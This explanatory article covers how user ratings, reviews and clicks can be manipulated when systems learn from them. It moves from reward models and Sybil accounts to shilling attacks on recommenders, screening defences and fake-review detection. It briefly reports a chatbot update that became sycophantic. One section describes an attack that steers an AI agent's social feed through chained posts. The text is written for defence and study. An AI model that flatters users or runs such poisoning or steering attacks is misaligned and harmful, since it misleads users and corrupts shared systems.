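# User Ratings and Comments as Untrusted Training Data: Manipulation and Screening

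## How user feedback reaches a learning system, and why it can be manipulated

Many computer systems adjust their behavior using feedback from their users. A shop ranks products by star ratings, a mail service tunes its spam filter on the messages people report, and a chatbot company retrains its model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A *feedback signal* is any rating, click, vote, report or comment that a system uses in this way. Such feedback is cheap to collect and often useful, since users know things about a product or an answer that its maker does not. But using it also gives some control over the system to anyone who can open an account. Even honest feedback can make a system worse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training rewards for an April 2025 update to ChatGPT included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew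 the update within days because the model had become too agreeable.

Dishonest feedback is the harder problem. *Coordinated manipulation* is feedback that several people or accounts give together to change a system's output rather than to report their own opinions.

### From one click to everybody's output

The simplest case involves no machine learning. A shop stores a customer's four-star rating with the product, averages it with everyone else's, and shows the average to the next visitor. The rating therefore changes what other people see and, if the shop sorts products by average rating, probably what some of them buy.

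User feedback takes a longer route into a chatbot. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's process for improving the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. When a user taps thumbs-up on a character's reply, Meta logs the tap and uses such taps to train a fairly small model to predict how likely a user is to give a thumbs-up to any reply in any conversation. Meta also selects conversations from daily traffic, filtering them for privacy and safety, removing near-duplicates, and limiting any single character to 3% of the sample. For each selected conversation, a candidate model writes several new replies. Meta scores them, keeps the best one if its score passes a threshold, and trains the next chat model on the replies it kept. The thumbs-up predictor helps with this selection. Meta then gives the new version to a random tenth of users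 for a week while another tenth keeps the old one, and compares how much the two groups use the product.

By the end, the original tap no longer exists as a separate record. It slightly changed a predictor, which affected the choice of training replies and, in turn, the wording that millions of other people read. The 3% cap is applied per character to maintain variety, so it does not stop one busy user from rating many different characters.

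Meta released eight versions in roughly nine months after the public launch. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can move faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can collect reactions to its coding model, turn them into rewards, adjust the model, test it and release it in about five hours. It also reports that the signal is noisy and that progress needs large batches. Large batches happen to offer some protection against manipulation, since any one user contributes only a small part of the total. But the short cycle makes manipulation harder to catch, because people have little time to notice odd feedback.

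### What each kind of feedback lets a user control

A star rating lets a user give an item one number on a fixed scale, so the most a single account can do is give the highest or lowest score.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer is only a single yes or no, but it is attached to a conversation that the user helped to write. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training* says that when a user gives either rating, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may train models on this feedback. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that users who have opted out of training can still choose to send feedback. A person with an agenda can therefore write the question, steer the chatbot to the desired answer and then approve it. Anthropic removes the link to the user's identity before using the feedback, which protects privacy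 but must also make it harder for anyone working on the data later to see that forty ratings came from one person.

A user who votes between two answers controls which one ranks higher in that comparison. An abuse report can only count against its target, and its effect depends on what the operator does with it. At Meta, a report on a character triggers a human review, so the reporter can only draw attention to a complaint. On a site that automatically removes items after a certain number of reports, the same report would be much more powerful.

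Users also give implicit feedback through behaviour they don't intend as a rating. Meta records whether the user writes again within ten minutes of a reply. Cursor looks at whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied message. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small language model that learns from its users while in service, warns that behaviour is a biased signal. A click shows at most that the user preferred that link to the others displayed, so systems that learn from clicks treat them as relative preferences. The same study notes that implicit signals have nonetheless proved more useful than explicit ratings. Faking them takes more work than tapping a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but a script can automate it.

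Written comments give users the most control over their feedback, because they choose its content as well as the verdict. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) shows how a model can learn from an ordinary follow-up message. For example, a user might ask for a yes or a no, get a longer answer, and complain. The method computes the probability of each word in the model's reply twice, once from the original question alone and once with the complaint added. The difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities is the training signal, and words that are less probable with the complaint added become less likely in future. This is a sensible way to learn from a fair complaint, but it would work just as well with a false one, which would let the user influence the model's choice of individual words.

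### Reward models and preference tuning

*Preference tuning* adjusts a language model to give more of the responses people rated highly and fewer of those they rated poorly. The model writes responses to a prompt, each response is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This requires far more scores than people can provide, so developers usually train a *reward model*, which learns from human judgements to predict how highly people would rate a response. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from pairs of better and worse responses.

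A common kind of reward model, and the kind Meta uses, learns from pairs. It gives each response a score *r*, and it treats the probability that people prefer response A to response B as

σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted probability of being preferred. With a one-point gap, the higher-scoring response has a 73% probability, and with a two-point gap, 88%. For each pair that people have judged, training adjusts the scores to reduce −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the chosen response already scores much higher than the rejected one.

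By the formula, if a good answer already scores two points above a bad one, another honest judgement in its favour widens the gap with strength 1 − 0.88, or 0.12. A false judgement in favour of the bad answer narrows the gap with strength 0.88, about seven times as much. The two effects balance at a gap of two points when roughly 12% of the judgements on that comparison are false. To reverse the ranking, false judgements need to outnumber only the honest judgements on answers of that kind, and there may be just three of these on an obscure subject.

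Tuning also amplifies a reward model's errors, because it pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Nie and colleagues had this problem even without an attacker. When the reward model judged replies to ordinary users' prompts, their twelfth version won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor, far above the usual range, but it won only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. When real people used it, one of Meta's two measures of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. Meta takes its main reward from trained annotators and gives users' signals a supporting role, because it finds the signals noisy even after extensive filtering.

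NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines *data poisoning* as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It traces the first cases to a system for recognising computer worms in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008. The attacker may want to worsen the model's performance generally, change its output on a few chosen cases, or plant a backdoor, which is a pattern that triggers the wrong output whenever it appears. NIST also distinguishes attackers who control the labels on the examples from those who control only the content. A chatbot user who can rate responses has some control over both. The *poisoning rate* is the share of the training examples that the attacker supplied or altered.

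### Ten extra ratings

If a product has 40 ratings, eight at each level from one star to five, its average is 3.0. If someone adds ten five-star ratings, the average rises to 3.4. If a model were trained on the resulting 50 ratings, the poisoning rate would be 20%.

Adding *m* fives to *n* ratings with an average of *a* raises the average by m(5 − a)/(n + m). Ten fives raise an average of 3 by 0.4 when there are 40 honest ratings, but by only about 0.005 when there are 4,000. With 4,000, a shift of 0.4 would take a thousand fives. Popular items therefore have some protection because they have many ratings. New and obscure items have very little, and their sellers are often the ones who most want to raise the average. Publishing the median (the middle rating) instead of the average would not help in the 40-rating example, because the ten fives move the median from 3 to 4.

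The ten fives might come from ten people, but it takes less effort for one person to submit them all from ten *Sybil accounts*, which are accounts that one person or group controls and presents as separate users. The term comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which examines how a computer on a network could tell that two names belong to two different participants. The computer can test this directly by demanding something that one participant could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same moment. Douceur proves that an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten participants. If the tests take place at different times, there is no limit, since the same machine can take the test again under a new name. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much either, because an attacker who holds enough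 accepted names can use them to vouch for any number of others. A system that can withstand a fraction φ of false identities can therefore withstand only a fraction φ/g of dishonest participants if each of them runs *g* identities. For example, if each dishonest person runs ten accounts, a site that can cope with 20% false accounts may fail when only 2% of the people using it are dishonest.

Douceur's impossibility result concerns networks with no central authority. It does not strictly apply to a rating site, because the site's owner could in principle require one certified account per person. However, *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* observes that certification in practice needs a manual or in-person check, which may be costly and slow on a large system. Most online platforms settle for texting a code to a phone number.

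*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) shows how little it can cost to get past that barrier, tracking the daily price of text-message verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Over the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. An Amazon verification cost an average of $0.12 worldwide. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Even a buyer who paid for every failure at the worse vendor would pay only about five times the list price. These prices cover only the verification, and an account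 that looks as if a real person has been using it costs more.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses a game theory model to show a second harm that arises when people can easily change their names. In the model, strangers meet repeatedly in pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate, because a cheater's record carries over to the next meeting. If names are free to replace, a cheater can come back as a newcomer. The community can respond by treating all newcomers badly until they have proved themselves, though this also harms the honest ones. Friedman and Resnick prove that, once a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation than this. A rating site that gives little weight to new accounts makes the same tradeoff, because it also discounts the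 honest opinions of people who have just arrived.

Friedman and Resnick consider two solutions. One is an entry fee, which lets the community trust newcomers but keeps out people who have little to gain from joining. The other is a certificate that gives each person a single pseudonym for life in a given community, with no link to their real name. This would preserve both anonymity and accountability, but someone would still have to make sure that nobody gets more than one certificate for the same community.

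### Motive, and the missing answer

People manipulate feedback because other people act on the result. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) examines a working system that scores buyers' reviews on a shopping site and shows the highest-scoring reviews first. Its hypothetical attacker poses as an ordinary buyer, submits variations of a review, watches where each one appears on the page, and refines the wording until a flattering review of one product, or a damaging review of a rival's, reaches the top. The system's operators agreed that this kind of attack was their greatest risk, since it misleads buyers and harms sellers. The attack works on a model that has already been trained, but if the site later retrained on its reviews, the attacker would also be supplying training data.

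If a user lies to a system that serves only that user, the liar suffers the consequences, but in a shared system other users do too. Buyers who read a planted review, for example, never dealt with the attacker and have no way of knowing that they should complain.

Systems that learn from user feedback also have few ways to detect false ratings. An engineer can check a suspect thermometer against a good one, but there is no similar reference for how much a person liked a film. *Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data* (Gheyas, Asghar and colleagues, 2025) divides the trustworthiness of public contributions into accuracy (closeness to the facts), reliability (consistency over time and between sources) and credibility (the standing of the contributor). Accuracy mostly doesn't apply to opinions, which leaves agreement and reputation. Sybil accounts can fake both, because their owner can make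 them all agree and, with patience, give each one a respectable history.

Some ratings are based on more than opinion. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code soon finds out whether it works. *Learning through Discernment* recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. This seems right, but it excludes ratings on much of what people ask chatbots, including most questions they ask because they don't know the answer.

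### Mistakes, skewed opinion and manipulation

Much bad feedback is accidental. People click the wrong rating, or rate the delivery when the site asked about the book. These errors go in all directions and largely cancel as ratings accumulate. In the example of 40 ratings, the standard error of the average, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move it, is about 0.22. Ten times as many honest ratings would cut it to 0.07. Collecting more data therefore reduces the effect of careless errors, but it reduces the effect of manipulation only if fake ratings grow more slowly than honest ones.

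Honest feedback can also be biased, and collecting more of it does not remove the bias. In the early days of eBay, buyers and sellers rated each other and apparently withheld deserved criticism for fear of retaliation. Friedman and Resnick mention this, and also a buyer who, after a mix-up, received a cheque for more than the purchase price with a request not to leave a negative comment. A buyer who keeps quiet out of fear skews the ratings without trying to deceive anyone, whereas this seller tried to pay for a buyer's silence. The record looks the same in both cases because the complaint is simply missing.

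Manipulation is defined by its purpose, which log files don't record. A singer's fans may all give five stars on the same evening and each mean it sincerely. A hundred real people with one account apiece may agree in a chat group to give low ratings to a restaurant where none of them has eaten, and a check for Sybil accounts would not flag any of them. Operators have to infer intent from timing, wording and patterns of agreement, and they will sometimes be wrong about honest people, so how harshly they act on the inference matters. Friedman and Resnick analyse a strategy in which everybody permanently stops cooperating after a single act of cheating. In theory it sustains perfect cooperation, but one accidental error is enough to end it.

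The defences fall into three families. *Screening* finds suspect feedback or suspect users and removes or down-weights them before training. It would have to tell the ten extra fives from the eight honest ones, which is impossible from the ratings alone. Discarding data can also have unexpected effects. Cursor used to discard examples in which its coding model issued an invalid command. It stopped after training produced a model that issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example carried no penalty.

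An *influence limit* caps how much any one account can change the result, whether or not the account is under suspicion. Allowing one rating per account is one such limit, and in the example it forced the attacker to use nine more accounts. The remaining type of defense checks feedback, or the updated model, against *trusted reference data*, a small set of examples or measurements from a controlled source. If a panel of known customers gave an average rating of 3.0, that would cast doubt on a public score of 3.4. The panel would have to be large enough that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, and someone would have to decide whose tastes it should represent.

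## Fake profiles in recommender systems, from 2002

A recommender system predicts a separate score for each person, unlike a shop's average rating, which is the same for every visitor. Ten extra ratings of five therefore do little for a product unless the system treats the accounts behind them as similar to real customers, so an attacker has to invent whole users with their own tastes. A *fake-profile attack*, also called shilling or profile injection, adds such users, with chosen ratings, to a recommender system. *Promoting Recommendations* (O’Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre, 2002) was among the first papers to study it. In that version and most later ones, the attacker can open accounts and rate things but cannot alter anyone else's ratings.

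### Predicting a rating from similar users

*Collaborative filtering* predicts how much a person will like something from the ratings of other people. The classic version, user-based filtering, looks for people with similar taste. It usually measures the similarity of users *u* and *v* by the Pearson correlation of their ratings:

w(u,v) = Σ (r_ui − r̄_u)(r_vi − r̄_v) / √[ Σ (r_ui − r̄_u)² × Σ (r_vi − r̄_v)² ]

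Here r_ui is user *u*'s rating of item *i*, the sums run over the items both users have rated, and r̄_u is *u*'s average on those items. The result is 1 when the two sets of ratings rise and fall together and −1 when they move in opposite directions. Because the formula subtracts each person's average, a generous rater and a harsh one can still match.

The system then takes the *k* most similar users who have rated the item, called neighbours, and predicts

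p(u,i) = r̄_u + Σ w(u,v)(r_vi − r̄_v) / Σ |w(u,v)|

where each average now covers everything that user has rated. In words, the prediction is the user's own average, moved up or down by how much the neighbours liked the item compared with their usual ratings.

Suppose that a small bookshop has four real customers, and that an attacker has added two invented ones to promote the target book.

| User | Book A | Book B | Book C | Book D | Target | Similarity to Anna |
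|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | ? | |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Carla | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Dev | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | −0.97 |
| Fake 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Fake 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.89 |

The shop uses up to three neighbours and ignores negative similarities. Before the attack, Anna's neighbours are Ben and Carla. Both rated the target below their own averages, and the formula predicts that Anna would rate it 1.9. After the attack, the two fake profiles push Carla out of the neighbourhood, and the prediction rises to 3.5.

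The attacker did not need to know anything about Anna. The fake ratings for books A to D are the real customers' average ratings, rounded to whole numbers, and they resemble Anna's because her tastes are fairly typical. A reader with Dev's tastes would see no change, because the fake ratings correlate negatively with Dev's.

If two users have rated only a few of the same items, those ratings are weak evidence of similar taste, so real systems often reduce the similarity scores of such pairs. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested a system that did this for pairs with fewer than 50 rated items in common. An attacker needs fake users with many ratings to influence such a system.

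### Four ways to fill in a profile

A fake profile gives the target item the highest rating to promote it, or the lowest to demote it. The rest of the profile is mostly *filler*, ratings of other items that make the account resemble a real user's. The four standard attacks differ in how they choose these other ratings.

| Attack | What the attacker needs to know | How the attacker fills in the profile |
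|---|---|---|
| Random | The average and spread of all ratings on the site | Random ratings around the site's overall average |
| Average | The average rating of each filler item | Random ratings around each item's own average |
| Bandwagon | A few items that very many people have rated | Top ratings for those items, random ratings for the rest |
| Segment | A few items that the intended audience loves | Top ratings for those items, the lowest rating for the rest |

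The average attack requires the most data, but many sites publish it. MovieLens, the film recommender that Lam and Riedl's research group runs, and the Internet Movie Database both show users the average rating of each film. The bandwagon attack needs only a list of bestsellers. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* that it is nearly as effective as the average attack, because a profile that praises very popular items has something in common with many people. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005) also found, in *Recommender Systems*, that attacks could succeed with little knowledge of the ratings. Keeping the statistics secret would therefore be a weak defence.

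The segment attack targets likely buyers. To promote a fantasy novel, an attacker would create fake profiles that give fives to the novel, Harry Potter and The Lord of the Rings, and ones to everything else. The low ratings matter against *item-based* filtering, which compares items instead of people. Because the fake profiles always rate the three titles high and everything else low, the system comes to treat the three as similar.

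### What the early experiments found

Lam and Riedl used 999,799 MovieLens ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users to try to raise or lower the predictions for 22 films, which had between 0 and 2,654 ratings each. The table shows how much the promoting attacks raised the average prediction on the five-point scale.

| Method | Attack | 25 fakes | 50 fakes | 100 fakes |
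|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| User-based | Average | 1.03 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Item-based | Random | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Item-based | Average | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Each fake rated every film in the system, so although 25 fakes were only 0.3% of the users, they supplied about 8% of all the ratings, and 100 fakes supplied about 25%. A shift of a full point is less alarming at those poisoning rates than it would be at 0.3%. Lam and Riedl also point out that an operator could easily spot users with so many ratings.

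Most shops show customers a list of recommendations, so Lam and Riedl also counted how many of the 22 films appeared in each user's top 40. They chose 40 because half of MovieLens users' searches for recommendations ended within the first 40 films. With user-based filtering, the mean number of these films in a user's top 40 rose from 0.57 to about 11.5 after an average attack with 100 fake profiles. With item-based filtering, it stayed below one after every promoting attack.

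Item-based filtering resists fake profiles better because it predicts Anna's rating of a film from her own ratings of similar films. A fake user's rating can affect that prediction only indirectly, by changing which films the system treats as similar, which also depends on the ratings of every real user who rated them. But when Lam and Riedl used random profiles to try to push films down the recommendations under item-based filtering, the films appeared in users' top 40 more often than before, and the researchers could not explain why.

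Williams and colleagues at DePaul University, including Bamshad Mobasher and Robin Burke, designed the segment attack to exploit item-based filtering. They tested it on a smaller MovieLens set of 100,000 ratings by 943 people, adding fake profiles equal to about 1% of the users, or roughly ten accounts. The profiles gave top ratings to popular horror films such as *Alien* and *Psycho*. The average effect over all users was unremarkable, but among people who had given high ratings to at least three of the horror films, item-based predictions for the target rose by about 0.6 points, and user-based predictions rose more. A seller of horror films wants to reach these people, so the average over all users understates the attacker's gain.

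The DePaul team also tested a method that sorts users into overlapping groups and makes predictions from each group's combined profile. It resisted the segment attack better than item-based filtering, especially when there were few fakes, and its errors levelled off once the fakes exceeded about 5% of users. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Van Roy and Yan (2009) also found, through theory and experiment, that neighbour methods are highly susceptible to manipulation. What they call linear methods were more resistant. In these, roughly speaking, a batch of new ratings moves predictions only in proportion to its size. Mobasher, in *Secure Personalization*, suggested combining ratings with knowledge about the items themselves. Opening fake accounts does not change details such as a book's subject or author.

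Items with few ratings were the easiest to promote. In Lam and Riedl's strongest attack on user-based filtering, the number of ratings a film already had explained 87% of the variation in how much its place in users' top 40 improved. They advised operators to give new items initial ratings from professional critics or trusted volunteers, an early use of trusted reference data.

All these attackers were researchers, and evidence of real attacks is harder to find. Lam and Riedl began their study partly because a long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were shilling new films. They looked hard and found no sign of it. On the news site Digg, however, a market for votes developed. According to Data Skeptic's *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, companies rarely share data about attacks because doing so could help attackers. The experiments therefore show what fake profiles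 can do to a particular algorithm, but not how often attacks succeed on commercial sites.

### Finding the odd profiles

Operators may miss an attack if they monitor only overall accuracy, because a system can remain accurate on average while its predictions for a few items change a lot. In Lam and Riedl's tests, the average error never rose by more than 0.023 points, even when predictions for the target films had moved by more than a point. O'Mahony and colleagues had already distinguished accuracy from stability.

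Early screening methods looked for profiles with unusual statistics. Williams and colleagues used a measure called the weighted degree of agreement, which adds up the following quantity over everything a user has rated:

|user's rating − item's average rating| / number of ratings the item has

Dividing by the number of ratings makes the measure very sensitive to items with few ratings. One of Lam and Riedl's target films had eight ratings and an average of 2.88, so a rating of five adds 0.27 to the user's total. Another had 2,654 ratings and an average of 3.74, so a five adds only 0.0005. This helps to catch people promoting obscure items, but it also makes honest people look suspicious if they love films that few others have seen.

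The DePaul team combined such measures in a decision tree, a program that learns a series of yes-or-no tests, and trained it on real profiles mixed with simulated segment attacks. It detected new segment attacks well, but this doesn't show how well it would detect an attack that nobody had simulated. The team also makes a broader and more persuasive argument that attackers must make their profiles less extreme to evade screening, which makes each profile less effective. They then need more profiles, and a large group is easier to notice.

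In 2007, Mehta, Hofmann and Fankhauser applied *principal component analysis*, which analyzes all users at once, to fake profiles. The method measures how each pair of users' ratings vary together, then finds the few patterns of taste that account for most of the differences among users. Someone who loves horror and hates musicals contributes strongly to some of these patterns. Fake profiles from a random or average attack tend to contribute little, because their filler ratings are mostly noise around an average and reflect no particular taste. The operator ranks users by their contributions and removes those at the bottom.

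This method needs no examples of past attacks, but the operator has to decide how many users to remove. Some honest people have bland tastes and will rank near the bottom too. An attacker could also copy the ratings of real people, which would give the fake profiles believable tastes.

### Limiting influence instead of judging users

In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami describe an *influence limiter* that lets a rater affect predictions only in proportion to how useful that person's earlier ratings were, so the system doesn't have to decide who is fake.

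Suppose the system predicts that Anna will give a film 3.0, and a new rating from Ben moves the prediction to 3.5. If Anna later gives the film a 4, Ben has reduced the error from 1.0 to 0.5 and earns half a point of credit. If she gives it a 2, he has increased the error from 1.0 to 1.5 and loses half a point. Before Ben's next rating takes effect, the limiter shrinks its influence so that the harm it could do is at most his credit so far plus a small allowance, c/n.

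The operator chooses *n*, the number of fake accounts the system must withstand, and *c*, the total damage it can tolerate. No account can do net harm of more than c/n, so *n* accounts together cannot do more than *c*. With n = 1,000 and c = 10, each new account starts with an allowance of 0.01 points of harm. An attacker can still raise that allowance by rating honestly and then use it to lie, but by then the fake accounts have done about as much good as they can do harm. Copying other people's opinions raises the allowance little, because a rating that repeats what the system already predicts barely changes the prediction.

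The method also works for matters of taste, which have no correct answer, because it tests each rating against Anna's own later opinion. It can only do this for films that she goes on to rate, but it works no matter how few of the other raters are honest.

This protection also limits honest newcomers, who start with the same tiny allowance as the fakes. Resnick and Sami prove that the information the limiter discards from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/c). They also prove that any system with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard an amount that grows at the same rate. A well-informed rater and a random guesser look alike for the first several ratings, so a system can't restrain the guesser without also restraining the informed rater.

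The information lost from honest raters grows only logarithmically with the number of fake accounts the system is set to withstand. With *c* fixed at 1, protecting against a million fake accounts loses only twice as much information from each honest rater as protecting against a thousand. At ten cents per phone verification, a thousand accounts cost an attacker about $100 and a million about $100,000, so the stronger setting may well be worth the extra loss. No setting can protect against an unlimited number of accounts, because the system would have to ignore every rater.

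The guarantee also covers only immediate damage. A false rating can change which users count as similar and so distort later predictions, and an attacker who knows the formula can plan for this. Resnick and Sami left that problem open. The later *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* offers a related guarantee for communities whose members decide whether to deal with one another. It limits the damage from each malicious user and protects every group of honest users simultaneously, even when the groups have incompatible tastes.

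### Attacks that learn

People designed the four standard attacks by hand. An attacker who knows a recommender's equations can instead calculate which fake ratings would raise the target most, and one who doesn't can learn by trial and error. PoisonRec, presented by Song and colleagues in 2020, uses reinforcement learning for this trial and error. A program chooses which items a group of fake accounts click, receives a reward based on how often the recommender then shows the target to users, and gradually adjusts its choices. Shapira and colleagues' attacker on the review-ranking system learned from the page in much the same way. On a real site each trial could be slow, since the attacker may have to wait for the recommender to update.

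A detector trained on older attacks may not recognise learned ones. *PORE*, by Jia, Liu and colleagues, describes a cycle in which attacks and defences keep overtaking each other, and tries to end it with a mathematical guarantee. The method trains many recommenders on random samples of the users and combines their recommendations by vote, so a small number of fake profiles can affect only some of the votes. The guarantee covers untargeted attacks, which try to make recommendations worse in general, but not a seller's attempt to promote one product.

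### Steering an AI agent's feed

Some of the users who click "like" are now AI agents that manage a person's social media account. *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026) shows how an attacker could influence what such an agent sees without creating fake raters. The attacker only publishes posts, and the agent's own likes then affect what it is shown.

They studied a simplified version of the recommender in OASIS, a simulated social network. It represents the user's profile and each post as lists of numbers and measures the similarity between them. If the user has already liked some posts, it ranks a new post by

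score = similarity to the user × (1 + average similarity to recently liked posts)

The attack uses a chain of posts in five stages. The first stage closely matches the user's profile, and each later stage matches it a little less while staying similar to the stage before. Suppose a stage-five post has a similarity to the user of 0.68, and an ordinary post has 0.80. With no likes recorded, the ordinary post ranks higher. But if the agent has recently liked stage-four posts, the stage-five post might have a similarity of 0.95 to them, for a score of 0.68 × (1 + 0.95) = 1.33. The ordinary post's similarity to those likes might be only 0.58, for a score of 0.80 × (1 + 0.58) = 1.26, so it now ranks lower.

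The chain can only end at a post that is similar enough to the user. Let σ be the similarity to the user of the last ordinary post that would make the shortlist without the attack. According to Xing and colleagues' analysis, the attacker's final post must have a similarity to the user of at least σ/(2 − σ²), even if all the recent likes are near-copies of it. When σ is 0.80, the minimum is about 0.59.

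Their experiments used 50 user profiles, 2,000 ordinary posts and, for each user, 200 posts from the attacker. In each of 400 rounds, the recommender shortlisted 100 posts and showed the agent ten of them, chosen at random. Six language models were tested as the agent. On average, posts from the final stage first filled half the feed between rounds 179 and 247, depending on the model. Between 48 and 68 of the attacker's posts made the shortlist although their similarity to the user alone would not have qualified them. The attack worked even when the attacker's posts were not especially appealing. GPT-5.4 liked them more often than ordinary posts, but GPT-5.4-nano liked most kinds slightly less often. The attack also worked on OpenClaw, a widely available agent program, though with a restricted set of actions.

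The gradual chain mattered less than the theory suggests. When Xing and colleagues published only final-stage posts, the posts still reached 40 of the 50 users, while chains of several stages eventually reached all 50. The attacker had written the posts by adapting ordinary ones, so liking the originals was often enough for a user to be shown the copies. The simulation left out the age of posts and other people's reactions, which real platforms may take into account. The main experiments measured what the agents saw and liked, but didn't test whether the posts led them to do anything harmful.

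The defences against fake profiles offer little help here because this attack relies on the user's own ratings. There are no fake raters to screen out, and the influence limiter restrains other people's ratings. The operator can still change the formula. Later stages arrived sooner when Xing and colleagues gave past likes more weight, and somewhat later when they averaged over the last ten or twenty likes instead of five. Giving likes less weight should therefore slow the attack, but the feed would also adapt more slowly when the user's interests really change.

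## Fake reviews and the screening of written text, from 2008

The fake profiles that distort recommender systems consist only of numbers. Most shops also ask customers for a few sentences, so the operator can also check whether the wording matches another review or contradicts the star rating. Rahimi and El Bakkali (2014), in *A New Trust Reputation System for E-Commerce Applications*, proposed a system that would compare each rating with its text and then ask the reviewer to like or dislike between four and ten short comments about the same product. The answers would determine how trustworthy the reviewer was rated. The proposal covers the scoring but assumes that others will supply the software to analyse the text.

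A false review can also mislead readers more than a false rating can. One false rating has a limited effect on an average, but a vivid story about a cockroach in the soup may put off a reader who has seen fifty good ratings. Honest reviews are public, so anyone writing a fake one can study how they are worded.

### Copied reviews

Jindal and Liu (2008), in *Opinion Spam and Analysis*, published the first study of fake reviews, using 5.8 million reviews by 2.14 million people that they had collected from Amazon in June 2006. They labelled 470 advertisements, other irrelevant posts and similar reviews by hand, and a classifier trained on the labels ranked such posts as more likely to be spam than ordinary reviews almost every time. But when they read a large number of reviews, they could not reliably pick out the dishonest ones.

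They therefore looked for copying. Their method splits each review into pairs of neighbouring words and calculates

similarity = pairs that both reviews contain / pairs that either review contains

A score of at least 90% counts as a copy. Suppose someone reposts a 60-word review with one word changed in the middle. The two versions share 57 of their 61 distinct word pairs, or 93%, so the method catches the copy. If the person changes two words in different places, the score falls to 55 out of 63, or 87%, and the method misses the copy.

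Jindal and Liu found 55,319 suspicious copies, about 1% of all the reviews. They left out cases where one account had posted the same text twice on one product, since the customer might have pressed the button again. They then trained a model to tell copies from other reviews of manufactured goods such as electronics, using 36 facts about the review, the reviewer and the product. The model scored a randomly chosen copy higher than a randomly chosen other review 78% of the time. With the text alone, the figure was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

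Jindal and Liu wanted the model to find fake reviews that were not copies. When they ran it on the remaining reviews, the highest-scoring tenth included 44% of those by people who had rated several products of one brand, all well below average. They took this as a sign that the model could identify malicious reviewers. The evidence is weak, because one of the model's inputs was the gap between a review's rating and the product's average. The copies used for training also included very few cases of several accounts praising one product in the same words, because about 95% of the copied reviews of manufactured goods came from single accounts that had pasted the same text onto different products.

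### Word patterns

Researchers can avoid guessing which reviews are fake by commissioning some. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, paid 400 people a dollar each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to write fake reviews of the 20 most popular hotels in Chicago. They asked each person to imagine working in a hotel's marketing department and to write a realistic, favourable review as if they were a guest. For comparison, the team took 400 five-star reviews of the same hotels from TripAdvisor, matched to the fakes for length. They excluded reviews by first-time reviewers, whom they considered more likely to be dishonest.

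The classifier gives every word and every pair of neighbouring words a weight, which is positive if it is more typical of genuine reviews and negative if it is more typical of fakes. It adds up the weights in a new review and labels the review fake if the total is negative. Ott and colleagues trained it on 16 of the hotels, tested it on the other four, and rotated the hotels until they had tested all 20. The classifier was right 89.6% of the time, and 89.8% when they added counts of words in 80 psychological categories. A version that used only parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, reached 73%.

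Three students who judged 160 of the reviews did much worse, scoring 62%, 57% and 53%, and only the first did clearly better than chance. They were too trusting, and one marked fewer than 12% of the reviews as fake, although half were. The team later added 400 fake and 400 genuine negative reviews. According to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021), which describes the collection as a widely used benchmark, people scored 61% on the negative reviews and 57% on the positive ones.

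The weights show which wording distinguished genuine reviews from fake ones. Genuine guests more often mentioned the bathroom, the floor and the location, and described things as small. The hired writers more often used "luxury", "vacation", "my husband" and "I", and repeated the name of the city. Ott and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to invent the layout of a place they have never visited. This is plausible, but a fake reviewer who knows about the finding can mention a small bathroom too.

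### The same test on Yelp

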